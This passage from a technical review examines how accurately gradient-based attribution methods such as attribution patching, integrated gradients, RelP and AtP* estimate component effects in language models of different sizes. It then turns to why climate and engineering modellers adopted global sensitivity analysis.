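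Depth can't easily explain the fall in Qwen2, although Rezaei Jafari and colleagues attribute the weakness of attribution patching to noisy gradients in deep networks. The smaller model has 24 layers and the larger one 28. Four extra layers would lower the correlation between gradients at two inputs by only about 7% at the rate that Balduzzi and colleagues derived for residual networks with batch normalization. The width changes much more, from 896 to 3,584, but none of the mechanisms in the previous section implies that greater width makes gradient explanations worse.

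Something else about Qwen2-7B may be responsible. RelP, a corrected version of attribution patching, also did much worse on this model, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.62, compared with at least 0.92 on other models. So the problem may not be specific to plain gradients.

### Errors by task

Zhang and Wang measured errors instead of correlations and found little effect of model size. For each model and task, they took the five attention heads with the largest true effects and computed the average error of attribution patching on them, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The tasks were IOI, completing factual statements, and Greater-Than, which uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32.

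| Model | IOI | Greater-Than | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (124M) | 18% | 44% | – |
| Pythia-410M | 22% | 36% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15% | – | 42% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 17% | – | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 20% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | – | – | 61% |

On IOI, the error stays between 15% and 22% over a 65-fold range of model sizes, and the second-smallest model has the highest error. On Greater-Than, the largest model has the smallest error. (Zhang and Wang also list an error of 7% for Gemma-2-2B on this task, but its tokenizer splits two-digit numbers, so the patch isn't comparable.) The error can differ much more between tasks within a single model. Llama-3.1-8B has an error of 20% on IOI and 53% on facts.

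The difference between tasks may come at least partly from how the prompts were corrupted. Zhang and Wang corrupted the IOI prompts by swapping names, but for the other two tasks they replaced the token at position 3 with a random one. The kind of corruption can greatly affect the error. Across all heads of Gemma-2-2B, the median error was 7% with random tokens, 16% with activations from an unrelated prompt and 18% with zeros. In Pythia-1B, random tokens instead gave the largest error, 43% compared with 13% to 14% for the other two methods, although Zhang and Wang treat the 43% as an outlier because the patches in that run were unusually large.

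The results for rankings are similar. On IOI, attribution patching found 88% of the top five heads in GPT-2 small, 82% in Pythia-410M, 87% in Gemma-2-2B and 78% in Llama-3.1-8B. The largest model has the lowest figure, but Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads and GPT-2 small has 144, so many more heads could be wrongly ranked in the top five. On facts, the method found less than half of the top five heads in small and large models alike, with 31% in Pythia-410M, 47% in Gemma-2-2B and 46% in Llama-3.1-8B.

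Ranking all the heads is a stricter test. Going by the rank correlations Zhang and Wang report for IOI, attribution patching puts two random heads from the same model in the right order about 78% of the time in GPT-2 small, 68% in Pythia-410M, 83% in Gemma-2-2B and 70% in Llama-3.1-8B. Guessing would give 50%. Again, there is no steady trend with model size.

The two patching studies may differ on the effect of model size because they patched pieces of different sizes. Zhang and Wang's figures by model size are mostly for single heads, while Rezaei Jafari and colleagues patched larger pieces, such as the whole residual stream at a position. Patching a larger piece usually makes a larger change, and a straight-line estimate is less accurate for larger changes. In Zhang and Wang's results for Pythia-410M, the median error was 4% for heads and 45% for the residual stream. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it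 was 5% for heads and 46% for the output of an MLP layer.

So gradient explanations may get worse with model size mainly for large pieces, which would make both sets of results correct. This is a conjecture, because Zhang and Wang measured the residual stream only in GPT-2 small and Pythia-410M, neither of which is a large model.

### Models that differ only in size

Besides size, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B differ in training data, tokenizer, activation function and kind of normalization, and any of these could affect the accuracy of a gradient. Comparing models within a family removes most of these differences. Pythia is the cleanest family for this comparison because EleutherAI trained all its sizes on the same data in the same order.

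In Pythia, the deterioration is small. From 70 to 410 million parameters, the correlation for attention outputs falls from 0.98 to 0.88, and the other two correlations barely change. From 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, Zhang and Wang found that the median error for patches to a neuron's input barely changed, from 35.2% to 35.4%. The error for patches to a neuron's output rose from 4.3% to 6.2%. This rise is probably real, because the confidence intervals don't overlap, but an error of 6% is still small.

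Gemma-2 shows a somewhat larger change. On facts, the error for the top five heads rose from 52% with 2 billion parameters to 61% with 9 billion, based on 55 prompts. The Qwen2 models show by far the largest change, but they also differ the most in size, by a factor of 14, compared with six or seven for each Pythia comparison. Small losses could add up over a bigger jump in size, but Pythia's losses seem too small to explain Qwen2's collapse this way.

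Two models of similar size can also give opposite results. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) tested π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, which control robots using camera images and a written instruction. In both, a vision-language model with 2 to 3 billion parameters processes the images and the instruction, and a separate module generates the robot's movements.

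Wulff and Cangelosi altered the instructions in five ways, for example by changing "left" to "right" or by deleting the instruction. They then patched the residual stream of the movement module at 10,000 moments sampled from recorded demonstrations. Attribution patching closely tracked activation patching in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5.

Size is unlikely to explain such a difference. The movement module in π0.5 receives the instruction through attention layers it shares with the vision-language model, while the one in GR00T N1.7 has separate layers for reading the vision-language model's output. But the two models differ in other ways too, and comparing only two can't show which difference is responsible.

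The choice of score adds its own error. Wulff and Cangelosi measured the squared difference between the predicted and the correct movement. If this difference is $e$ in the corrupted run and a patch removes it completely, the score falls by $e^2$. The slope of the score is $2e$, so the gradient predicts a fall of $2e \times e = 2e^2$, which is twice the true effect. This would happen even if the network were linear. A patch that removes only a tenth of the difference has a true effect of $0.19e^2$ and a predicted one of $0.2e^2$. Attribution patching would therefore exaggerate the effects of the most important layers and estimate those of minor layers about right. Since the score was the same for both models, this can't fully explain the contrast between them.

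### Flat regions with sharp edges

If larger models do have worse gradients, one possible reason is that their outputs change in a more step-like way. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for such steps. They took two prompts and recorded the residual stream after the first layer at the last position, which gives two vectors, $A$ and $B$. Then they moved from $A$ to $B$ in a straight line, put each intermediate vector into the model in place of $A$, and measured how far the final vector had moved:

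$$d(\alpha) = \|F(A) - F(A + \alpha(B - A))\|.$$

Here $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1 and $F$ stands for all the later layers. If those layers were linear, $d$ would rise in a straight line.

For many pairs of prompts, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, and then hardly changed again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. They sampled 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books, and used OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion. In both families, the jump was steeper in larger models.

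Training had a similar effect. The curves were close to straight lines in models with random weights and got steeper during training. The steepening leveled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model than in the 7-billion-parameter one. This makes it hard to separate the effect of size from that of training, since a larger model may learn more from the same data. The straight lines before training are some evidence against severe shattering in transformers, because a gradient that behaved like white noise would make the output change erratically. The output also changed smoothly across a two-dimensional slice through the activations of untrained OLMo-7B, which has 32 layers.

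A steeper jump can be disastrous for a gradient at the starting point. Suppose the output follows an S-shaped curve along the path,

$$f(\alpha) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\alpha - 1/2)}},$$

where a larger $k$ means a sharper edge between the two flat parts. Attribution patching takes the slope at $\alpha = 0$ and extends it to $\alpha = 1$. The table compares the result with the true change. The middle column gives the steepest slope on the curve relative to that of a straight line with the same total change, which is close to what Janiak and colleagues measured.

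| $k$ | Steepest slope relative to a straight line | Gradient estimate as a share of the true effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3 | 55% |
| 10 | 2.5 | 7% |
| 20 | 5.0 | 0.1% |

Going from $k = 10$ to $k = 20$ only doubles the steepest slope, but it makes the estimate more than 70 times worse. The cause is again saturation, because the activation is in the middle of a flat region. On the edge of that region, the gradient would be too large, as it was for tied attention scores.

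The real curves may not have this exact shape. Janiak and colleagues did not compute gradients or compare any attribution method with patching. For several reasons, their result may not carry over to ordinary attribution patching.

They replaced the whole residual stream at one position, which is about the largest patch possible there. Patching one head moves the stream a much shorter distance. In the example with $k = 20$, if a patch covers only the first 5% of the path, the gradient estimate is 58% of the true effect, compared with 0.1% for the full path. Both the estimate and the effect are tiny over that first 5%, since the output has hardly started to change. They also patched after the first layer, so almost all of the model's layers came after the patch. When they patched Qwen2-1.5B after its seventh layer, the curves were smoother but still had a clear jump.

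The prompts were also unrelated, whereas patching experiments usually compare prompts that differ in a word or two. Janiak and colleagues tried a few such pairs. In Qwen2-0.5B, changing "a cloud of mist" to "a cloud of dust" gave nearly a straight line, but changing "The house at the end of the street was very" to "The house at the end of the street was in" gave a sharp jump. Similar meaning seems to matter more than the number of changed words. They also found a smaller contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs in the larger Qwen2 models, perhaps because those models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts. IOI pairs look alike but have different correct answers, so it isn't clear whether they would behave more like the similar pairs or the dissimilar ones.

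The distance $d$ also depends on the model's whole final vector, while an explanation usually concerns one score. Janiak and colleagues checked the difference between the logits of the top two predictions for the three dissimilar pairs in Qwen2-0.5B, and it jumped much as $d$ did.

If stable regions explain poor gradients, the models with the sharpest edges should have the worst estimates. The two Qwen2 models that appear in both studies fit this prediction. The 7-billion-parameter model has steeper jumps than the 0.5-billion one, and its correlation for the residual stream is a third as high. Gemma fits less well. Janiak and colleagues saw similar regions in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but name Gemma as an exception. Without sharp edges, Gemma should have good gradients. Gemma2-2B does have high correlations for attention and MLP outputs, but its correlation for the residual stream,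 0.391, is the second-lowest of the eight models. Janiak and colleagues don't specify which Gemma model they tried, so this is only a hint that something besides sharp edges contributes to poor gradients.

### How close to linear are large models?

A model with flat regions can still be nearly linear over short distances, even if its output jumps further away. Attribution patching results suggest that models are close to linear for small pieces such as single heads. Zhang and Wang report median errors for single heads of 5.1% in GPT-2 small, 4.1% in Pythia-410M, 5.4% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7.4% in Gemma-2-2B. The largest of these models has the largest error, but its typical estimate is still quite good. Errors for the top five heads are much higher, partly because the method's largest errors occur on heads whose activations change a lot.

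Attribution patching is even more accurate on smaller pieces. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that splits an activation into a sum of many directions, or features, of which only a few are active at a time. Zhang and Wang used one to split the residual stream of GPT-2 small at two layers, and patched about 2,500 features at each. The correlation between attribution patching and activation patching was above 0.999 at both layers. Patching the whole residual stream of the same model gave a median error of 42%. Zhang and Wang did not repeat the feature test on a larger model, so it does not show whether smaller pieces help as much at scale.

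A gradient explanation can be inaccurate even when a model is very smooth per unit of distance, because its accuracy depends on how much the slope changes over the length of a real patch. Zhang and Wang estimated how quickly the curvature changes along a patch. The median rate in Gemma-2-2B was about a seventh of the rate in GPT-2 small, but the median patch was longer (4.8, compared with 0.73). The bound on the error beyond the curvature term grows with the cube of the patch's length, so the median bound was about 37 times higher in Gemma-2-2B. The actual error beyond the curvature term was about 19 times higher. These are absolute errors, and some of the difference may arise because Gemma's heads have larger effects.

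### What the comparisons can't separate

The choice of ground truth complicates all of these results. Ye and colleagues counted an explanation as correct if it picked the planted example, while the patching studies compared estimates with activation patching. If a model relies on a default rule, its explanations could fail the first test but pass the second. Activation patching also understates the importance of components that have backups. If larger models have more backups, the ground truth changes with model size.

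The measures also differ. As a model grows, a correlation, an average error for the top five heads and a median error over all heads can move in different directions. For Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and Wang's median error over all heads is 7%, while their error for the top five heads on facts is 52%. The second number matters more to someone looking for the main causes of a behavior.

None of this evidence comes from very large models. Ye and colleagues tested models with up to 27 billion parameters and left out Llama-2-70B and Llama-3.1-405B because of limited computing resources. Zhang and Wang stopped at 9 billion and describe larger models as an open question. Larger models are hard to check partly because of the compute required. Finding the true effect of every head in Llama-3.1-8B takes 1,024 runs of the model for each pair of prompts, and a larger model has more heads and needs more compute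 per run. Researchers could reduce the compute by patching a random sample of heads instead of all of them. That would be enough to estimate the typical error, but not to find every important head that the gradient missed.

A better test of size would use one model family trained on the same data, and would measure small and large pieces on the same prompts with the same score. Pythia, which goes up to 12 billion parameters, would allow most of this, but its larger models are generally both deeper and wider, so it would not separate the effects of depth and width. The Qwen2 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters would help separate them, since both have 28 layers but the larger one is more than twice as wide. If attribution patching did much worse on the larger one, greater depth could not be the reason.

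## How much can be fixed while still using gradients?

Repairs to gradient explanations can remove most of the error on some tasks but very little on others. Some repairs change how the gradient passes backward through the network. Others compute gradients at more points than just the original input or activation, and most of the largest gains come from these. But the repairs that add points still cover only the states between one prompt and another.

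### Integrated gradients

A plain gradient misses a saturated input because it measures the slope only where the function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution* proposed integrated gradients as the remedy. The method averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$, and multiplies the average by the distance:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

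In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over $m$ points, each requiring one forward and one backward pass. For the saturated function $F(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, with the baseline at 0 and the input at 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average slope of ½ by the input change of 2 again gives the true change of 1. Ten points at $0.1, 0.3, \ldots, 1.9$ give the same answer, because five of them fall in the half where the slope is 1.

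With several inputs, the scores add up to the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline. How the method divides this total depends on the baseline. In the three-token model from the first section, $f = x_1^2 + x_2x_3$ and the input is (1, 3, 0). A baseline of (0, 0, 0) gives the tokens scores of 1, 0 and 0, while a baseline of (0, 0, 1) gives 1, 1.5 and −1.5. Both sets add up to 1, and both are correct, because each explains the change in output from a different baseline.

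No baseline is clearly neutral for text. Zeros have the drawback noted earlier, and padding tokens don't occur in ordinary sentences. Patching mostly avoids this problem because it uses the second prompt as the baseline.

The baseline may be one reason why integrated gradients did badly in the few-shot test described earlier, where a single example decides between two rules. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024), a revised version of the paper cited there, reports that integrated gradients was the least accurate gradient method on all six tasks and that the simple gradient norm was usually the best. The baseline was zeros, and using padding tokens instead gave even worse results in Gemma-2-2B.

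Ye and colleagues suspect that the path is the problem. For a single word such as "excellent", the path from zero might pass through something like "okay" and "good". In a few-shot prompt, all the examples fade in together, and a half-faded prompt may not define the same task, so the gradients there would describe how the model handles something else. They did not test this, and their setup suggests another explanation. They used the other gradient methods to explain the difference between the probabilities of the right answer and its rival, but used integrated gradients to explain the right answer alone. A token that makes both answers more likely could therefore get a high score only from integrated gradients. This probably makes integrated gradients look somewhat worse than it is.

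### Averaging over noise or over baselines

SmoothGrad, as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues summarize it, averages gradients over random perturbations of the input. With $n$ draws of noise $\varepsilon_j$, the average is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla f(x + \varepsilon_j),$$

and it takes $n$ forward and $n$ backward passes. This suits shattered gradients, whose random fluctuations cancel out in the average. It is a weak remedy for saturation. In the ReLU example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 reaches the sloping part from $x = 2$ only 2.3% of the time, so input-times-gradient rises from 0 to only 0.05. Doubling the noise raises it to 0.32, still far below 1, and noise that large may turn a word's embedding into something the model never saw in training.

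Expected gradients avoids the need to pick one baseline by drawing baselines at random from a dataset and taking the gradient at one random point on each path. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to pairs of prompts by using the second prompt as the baseline, so that each pair needs only one backward pass. In the ReLU example, a single random point gives a score of 2 half the time and 0 the other half. These scores average to the correct value of 1, but each one is off by 1. Over 100 pairs that behave like this, the average would typically be off by only 0.1, so the method is better suited to explaining a task than a single answer.

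### Changing the backward pass

Relevance patching, or RelP, computes gradients only at the original prompt but simplifies the transformer on the way back. The forward pass stays the same. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use three rules:

- **Normalization:** the backward pass treats the number that normalization divides by as a constant.
- **Activation functions:** GELU and SiLU, two smooth relatives of ReLU, multiply their input by a factor that depends on the input. The backward pass treats this factor as a constant.
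- **Gates:** some MLPs multiply two vectors that both depend on the same input. The backward pass halves the gradient of the product to avoid counting the input twice.

Elsewhere, the method uses ordinary gradients. Another rule treats attention weights as constants, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not use it in their experiments. The method takes two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as attribution patching.

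Two earlier examples show how the rules work. In the normalization example, component A contributed 3 to a stream of length 5. Removing it lowered the output by 0.4, while the gradient predicted 0.1. Treating the length as a constant gives 3 / 5 = 0.6, which is closer but too large, because the other component's contribution grows when A is removed. In the other example, the gradient counted one input twice and predicted a fall of 360 instead of 180, so halving it gives the exact answer.

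RelP correlated better with activation patching than attribution patching did in 23 of 24 comparisons across eight models. In GPT-2 large, it raised the correlation from 0.006 to 0.956 for MLP outputs and from 0.461 to 0.965 for attention outputs. For the residual stream, the correlation reached only 0.549 in Qwen2-7B, up from 0.230, and 0.769 in Gemma2-2B, but it was between 0.85 and 0.97 in the other six models.

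RelP also does not remove the decline in accuracy with model size, although it starts from a much higher level. Its residual-stream correlation falls with each increase in model size within a family, for example from 0.968 in GPT-2 small to 0.884 in GPT-2 medium and 0.853 in GPT-2 large.

AtP*, the improved attribution patching of Kramár and colleagues, targets two of the failures described earlier. It handles saturated attention with the exact softmax calculation explained above. For cancellation, it runs one backward pass per layer, each blocking the gradient through a different layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates.

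In the earlier example, a neuron's direct effect of 1.00 and estimated indirect effect of −0.99 left an estimate of only 0.01. Suppose the model has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of the 11 other layers. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00 and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01, so the average is 0.10. This happens to equal the true effect, but in general averaging only keeps such a neuron from dropping to the bottom of the list.

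Zhang and Wang built their own version of AtP* and tested it on Pythia-410M. It lowered the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, but lowered the error for neuron inputs only from 35.2% to 33.8%. These results may understate how well AtP* works, because Zhang and Wang describe its cancellation fix differently from Kramár and colleagues and count it as taking a single backward pass. AtP* also aims to avoid missing important components, and average error is a poor measure of that.

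### Correcting for curvature

The curvature term that flags bad estimates can also correct them. Zhang and Wang add it to the attribution patching estimate:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{HVP}} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\delta.$$

HVP stands for Hessian-vector product, the vector $H\delta$. Two backward passes compute it without the full Hessian. The first gives the gradient, and the second differentiates the dot product of that gradient with $\delta$. On Pythia-410M, the correction takes 2.8 times as long as attribution patching.

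A single correction assumes that the curvature stays roughly constant over the whole patch. The multi-step version divides the patch into $K$ equal parts and measures the slope and curvature again at the start of each one. If $g(t)$ is again the score after a fraction $t$ of the patch, the estimate is

$$\hat{\Delta}_K = \sum_{j=0}^{K-1}\left(\frac{g'(j/K)}{K} + \frac{g''(j/K)}{2K^2}\right).$$

The bound on the remaining error shrinks with the square of $K$, so using five steps makes the bound 25 times smaller. In the ReLU example, five steps from 2 to 0 measure the slope at 2, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4. The slope is 0 at the first three points and 1 at the last two, so the predicted fall is 0.8, compared with a true fall of 1. A single step predicts a fall of 0.

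The table gives the errors for the top five attention heads, measured as in the previous section.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Greater-Than | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
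| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

On IOI, five steps work about as well in Llama-3.1-8B as in GPT-2 small, despite the difference in size. In Pythia-410M, the patches are too large for a single step, which more than doubles the error. On facts, the correction barely helps.

Integrated gradients left an error of 41% on facts in Gemma-2-2B, even when only one head was moved at a time. On IOI in Pythia-410M, its error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. These errors are puzzling because when only one head moves, the average slope along its path times the distance equals its patching effect exactly, so more steps should bring the error close to zero. Perhaps the output changes too abruptly for even 35 steps to capture, or perhaps the estimates and the true effects don't measure quite the same change. In the second case, better gradients would not close the gap.

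The correction helps more reliably with large pieces of the model, which have the worst uncorrected estimates. One step lowered the median error from 45% to 14% for the residual stream of Pythia-410M, and from 46% to 16% for MLP outputs in Qwen2.5-1.5B. For neuron inputs, it helps a little less in a larger model. The error fell from 35% to 12% in Pythia-410M and from 35% to 16% in Pythia-2.8B.

Correcting only the components with high reliability scores saves compute. On IOI in GPT-2 small, a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute. A threshold of 0.3 was too strict for Pythia-410M, where it reduced the median error by only 10%.

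### One head at a time or all together

The compute these methods need depends on whether the heads are moved separately. For the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, running ten-step integrated gradients on each head separately takes 10,240 forward and backward passes per pair of prompts, which Zhang and Wang estimate at about 25 GPU-days per task. Moving all the heads together takes only ten forward and backward passes, but the scores then include the effects of heads changing jointly.

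The 25 GPU-days are unnecessary, because activation patching gives the exact effect of each head with 1,024 forward passes and no backward passes, which is less than a tenth of the work. Zhang and Wang count ten backward passes per head for the five-step curvature correction, the same as for ten-step integrated gradients, so the correction can take much less compute than integrated gradients only if the heads share their passes.

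They describe sharing them by computing $H\delta$ once for all heads and reading off each head's part. But each part then includes interactions with the other heads. Suppose the score is $M = ab$, and the patch moves both $a$ and $b$ from 0 to 1. Patching either one alone doesn't change the score, but the shared calculation gives each a correction of ½. Zhang and colleagues describe an alternative that multiplies the patches by random signs, so that the interactions cancel on average. This adds noise, which is worst when the interactions are strong.

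### Correcting estimates with a few exact measurements

Real patches can also show how far the gradient estimates are off. On a single prompt, the errors of many neurons in a layer have the same sign, so Zhang and colleagues measure a sample and shift the rest:

1. Estimate the effects of all neurons in a layer with attribution patching.
2. Sort them by the size of the estimate, divide them into eight equal groups and draw a small sample from each.
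3. Patch the sampled neurons for real, and add the median error to every unmeasured estimate.
4. Spend the remaining measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates.

If the errors in the sample are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.50, the median is 0.03, which suits most neurons. The mean, 0.124, would be too large for all but one of them.

With 256 exact measurements per layer, the method lowered the average error in Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26%, compared with patching only the largest estimates for the same amount of time. In Qwen3-32B, it lowered the error by 14% to 18% while measuring 1% of the neurons in each layer. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten largest effects in Gemma-2-9B, so the benefit there is more accurate numbers for the remaining neurons. The random sample is essential, because using the median error of the largest estimates instead made the results worse in eight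 of nine settings.

Errors can also recur from prompt to prompt. For attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, Zhang and colleagues measured the errors on some prompts and used them to correct estimates of each head's average effect on new ones. On factual completion, this reduced the error in these averages by 75% to 79%, with no measurements on the new prompts. The curvature correction did little on a similar task, although it was tested on the harder problem of estimating effects on single prompts.

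The same approach raised the error by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues had measured each head mainly on prompts where its estimate was large, and the estimate's errors on those prompts may not be typical. Where the correction helps, they project that it must be used on 500 to 2,700 prompts before it saves as much computation as the measurements required.

### Learning which components to keep

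Matryoshka attribution is a method for ranking components by training a mask over them. Arora and colleagues give every component a score of zero at the start and repeat these steps:

1. Draw a pair of prompts and a random number $k$ of components to keep.
2. Turn the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to $k$, with larger weights for higher scores.
3. Run the model on the first prompt. Replace each component's activation with a mixture of its own value and its value from the second prompt, in proportion to its weight.
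4. Measure how well the model still gives the first prompt's answer, and use the gradient of this result to update the scores.

For heads and MLP layers, the method takes 500 of these steps per task, each with one backward pass. It produces a single ranking for all the prompt pairs in the task.

Arora and colleagues compared it with other repairs on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers 12 combinations of models and tasks. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked components, replaces all the others with their values from the second prompt, and measures how much of the logit difference remains. It averages the result over sets of different sizes. A random ranking scores about 0.25. Scores can exceed 1 because leaving out components that reduce the logit difference can make it larger than in the whole model.

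| Method | Backward passes per task | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Input-times-gradient | 100–1,000 | 0.46 |
| Relevance patching | 100–1,000 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 500–5,000 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1,000–10,000 | 1.30 |
| Integrated gradients, 30 steps | 3,000–30,000 | 1.29 |
| Expected gradients | 100–1,000 | 1.31 |
| AttnLRP | 100–1,000 | 1.32 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 500 | 2.06 |

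Expected gradients does as well as ten-step integrated gradients with a tenth of the backward passes, as expected when averaging over many prompts. On IOI, ten-step integrated gradients scored between 1.37 and 1.59 in four models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, with no trend by model size. Input-times-gradient was close to random in all four, so its failure here has little to do with scale. Weak and strong methods disagreed mainly about MLP layers and much less about attention heads.

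Sampling more points generally helps, but AttnLRP matches integrated gradients even though it computes gradients only at the original prompt. It resembles relevance patching but also halves gradients where attention multiplies two quantities. The relevance patching in this comparison treated attention weights as constants. Removing that rule raises its score from 0.72 to 0.85 and brings it closer to the version Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested. AtP*'s score differed from that of attribution patching by at most 0.03 on the eight tasks where Arora and colleagues ran both.

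A method can score well on this benchmark without accurately estimating the effects of single components. Actually patching components one at a time scored 0.15 lower than ten-step integrated gradients on the benchmark's test set. GIM, a method by Edin and colleagues that gives more credit to joint effects in attention, had an average score of 1.31. But when Zhang and Wang used it to estimate the effects of single heads, it was less accurate than attribution patching in 12 of 13 comparisons. Crediting components for their joint effects helps in choosing a set of components but distorts estimates of their individual effects.

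Arora and colleagues prove that the first training step for the learned masks amounts, on average, to integrated gradients with extra weight on the middle of the path. A version that never updates its masks scores 1.33, about the same as integrated gradients, so the rise to 2.06 comes from training. During training, the model runs in many mixed states, with some components mostly intact and others mostly replaced. Part of the advantage may come from training on almost the same quantity the benchmark measures. On a second measure, which rewards small sets that keep the right answer ahead, integrated gradients does about as well as the learned masks.

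Even these mixed states lie between two prompts. Most of the repairs explain a single pair of prompts. Those that cover a task combine the results from many pairs, which can hide an effect. In the three-token model, changing token 3 from 0 to 1 raises the score by 3 when token 2 is 3 and lowers it by 3 when token 2 is −3. If the pairs include both cases equally often, the average effect of token 3 is zero, however accurately a method estimates each effect. Averaging squared gradients, as some global methods do, would prevent this cancellation.

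## Why did climate and engineering modelers turn from local derivatives to global measures?

Modelers turned to global measures because a derivative describes a nonlinear model only near the input values where they compute it, and because changing one input at a time can't reveal how inputs act together. Chaotic climate models pose another problem because the derivative of a long-run average can be extremely large even when the average responds smoothly. But derivatives are still standard for models with many inputs, and a large share of published studies still change one input at a time.

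### From one input to all of them

A local analysis doesn't have to use derivatives. A modeler can instead start from a nominal point, usually the most likely settings, and move one input at a time to its lowest and highest values while keeping the others at their nominal values.

Statisticians had an alternative to local derivatives before there were computer models. *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* (Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues, 2024) traces it to the experimental designs that Ronald Fisher formalized in the 1920s and 1930s and to the factorial designs that spread in the 1950s. A full factorial experiment tries every combination of the chosen input values, so it detects joint effects. But the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With two values per input, 8 inputs take 256 runs and 28 inputs take about 268 million.

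Methods for computer models had to work with far fewer. In the early 1970s, Cukier and colleagues developed the Fourier amplitude sensitivity test, mainly for chemistry. It varies all the inputs at once, each at its own frequency, and measures how strongly the output varies at each of those frequencies. In 1991 Morris proposed a screening method that needs fewer model runs. It changes one input at a time and repeats this from many starting points. The Russian mathematician Sobol' published a general way to divide the output's variance among single inputs and combinations of inputs, and it appeared in English in 1993.

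Some of the early demand came from engineers who modeled the disposal of nuclear waste. Between 1987 and 1994, a group of them compared their models in a joint program that included a benchmark for sensitivity analysis, and they developed two of the first software packages for it. Sensitivity analysis suits this problem because nobody can observe a repository for thousands of years to find out which assumptions matter.

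The European Commission's Joint Research Centre in Italy then became a center of the field. Its researchers helped build a community around a conference series that began in 1995, and they argued against local methods. In *Sensitivity Analysis should go Global*, Tarantola and Saltelli (2011) complained that changing one factor at a time was still the most popular practice despite its known shortcomings.

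### The ball inside the cube

Saltelli and Annoni gave the best-known argument against that practice in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010). Rescale every input so that its range has length 1. The possible combinations of $n$ inputs then fill a cube with sides of length 1, and the nominal point is at its center. Moving one input as far as it will go takes the model a distance of ½ from the center. Every one-at-a-time point therefore lies inside or on a ball of radius ½ that just touches the cube's faces. The ball's share of the cube's volume is

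$$V_n = \frac{\pi^{n/2}}{2^n\,\Gamma(n/2+1)},$$

where $\Gamma(n/2+1)$ is the factorial of $n/2$ when $n$ is even. For ten inputs this is $\pi^5/(1{,}024 \times 120)$, or 0.0025.

| Inputs | Share of the cube inside the ball | Distance to a corner, compared with distance to a face |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 1.4 times |
| 3 | 52% | 1.7 times |
| 10 | 0.25% | 3.2 times |

With ten inputs, 99.75% of the cube's volume lies outside the ball, and one-at-a-time points never fall there. Even inside the ball, they lie only on a cross of ten lines through its center.

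The argument proves that one-at-a-time analysis never tries combinations in which several inputs are far from their nominal values, but not that the model does anything unexpected there. If the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then varying each input alone is enough to predict the output at every corner of the cube, however many inputs there are. This fails for the product $x_1x_2$ with both inputs running from −½ to ½. Moving either input alone from the center leaves the output at 0, while the corners have values of ¼ and −¼. Saltelli (2016) describes the unexplored 99.75% as "total blindness" about the model, which is true of the product but not of the sum.

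Comparing volumes also makes global designs look better than they are. Dividing each of ten ranges in half splits the cube into 1,024 boxes, so 100 runs will leave at least 90% of the boxes empty however well the modeler spreads them out. Only about one random point in 400 falls inside the ball, so a random sample of ordinary size contains almost no direct evidence about the model near its nominal settings, which is a drawback for someone who trusts those settings and plans small changes to them.

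Using the cube also means assuming that every combination of input values is possible, but real inputs may rise and fall together, which rules out some of the corners. In *The Future of Sensitivity Analysis*, Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues note that nearly all applications assume uncorrelated inputs, and warn that ignoring correlations can bias the results or make them false.

### How many published analyses fall short?

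Saltelli and colleagues tried to measure the problem in a 2019 review. They searched the Scopus database for journal articles from 2012 to 2017 whose title, abstract or keywords mentioned sensitivity analysis, models and uncertainty, and found about 6,000. They selected the 20 most cited in each of 19 subject areas, assuming that other researchers copy highly cited work. They read 324 papers and excluded 44, some of which varied only one input, leaving 280.

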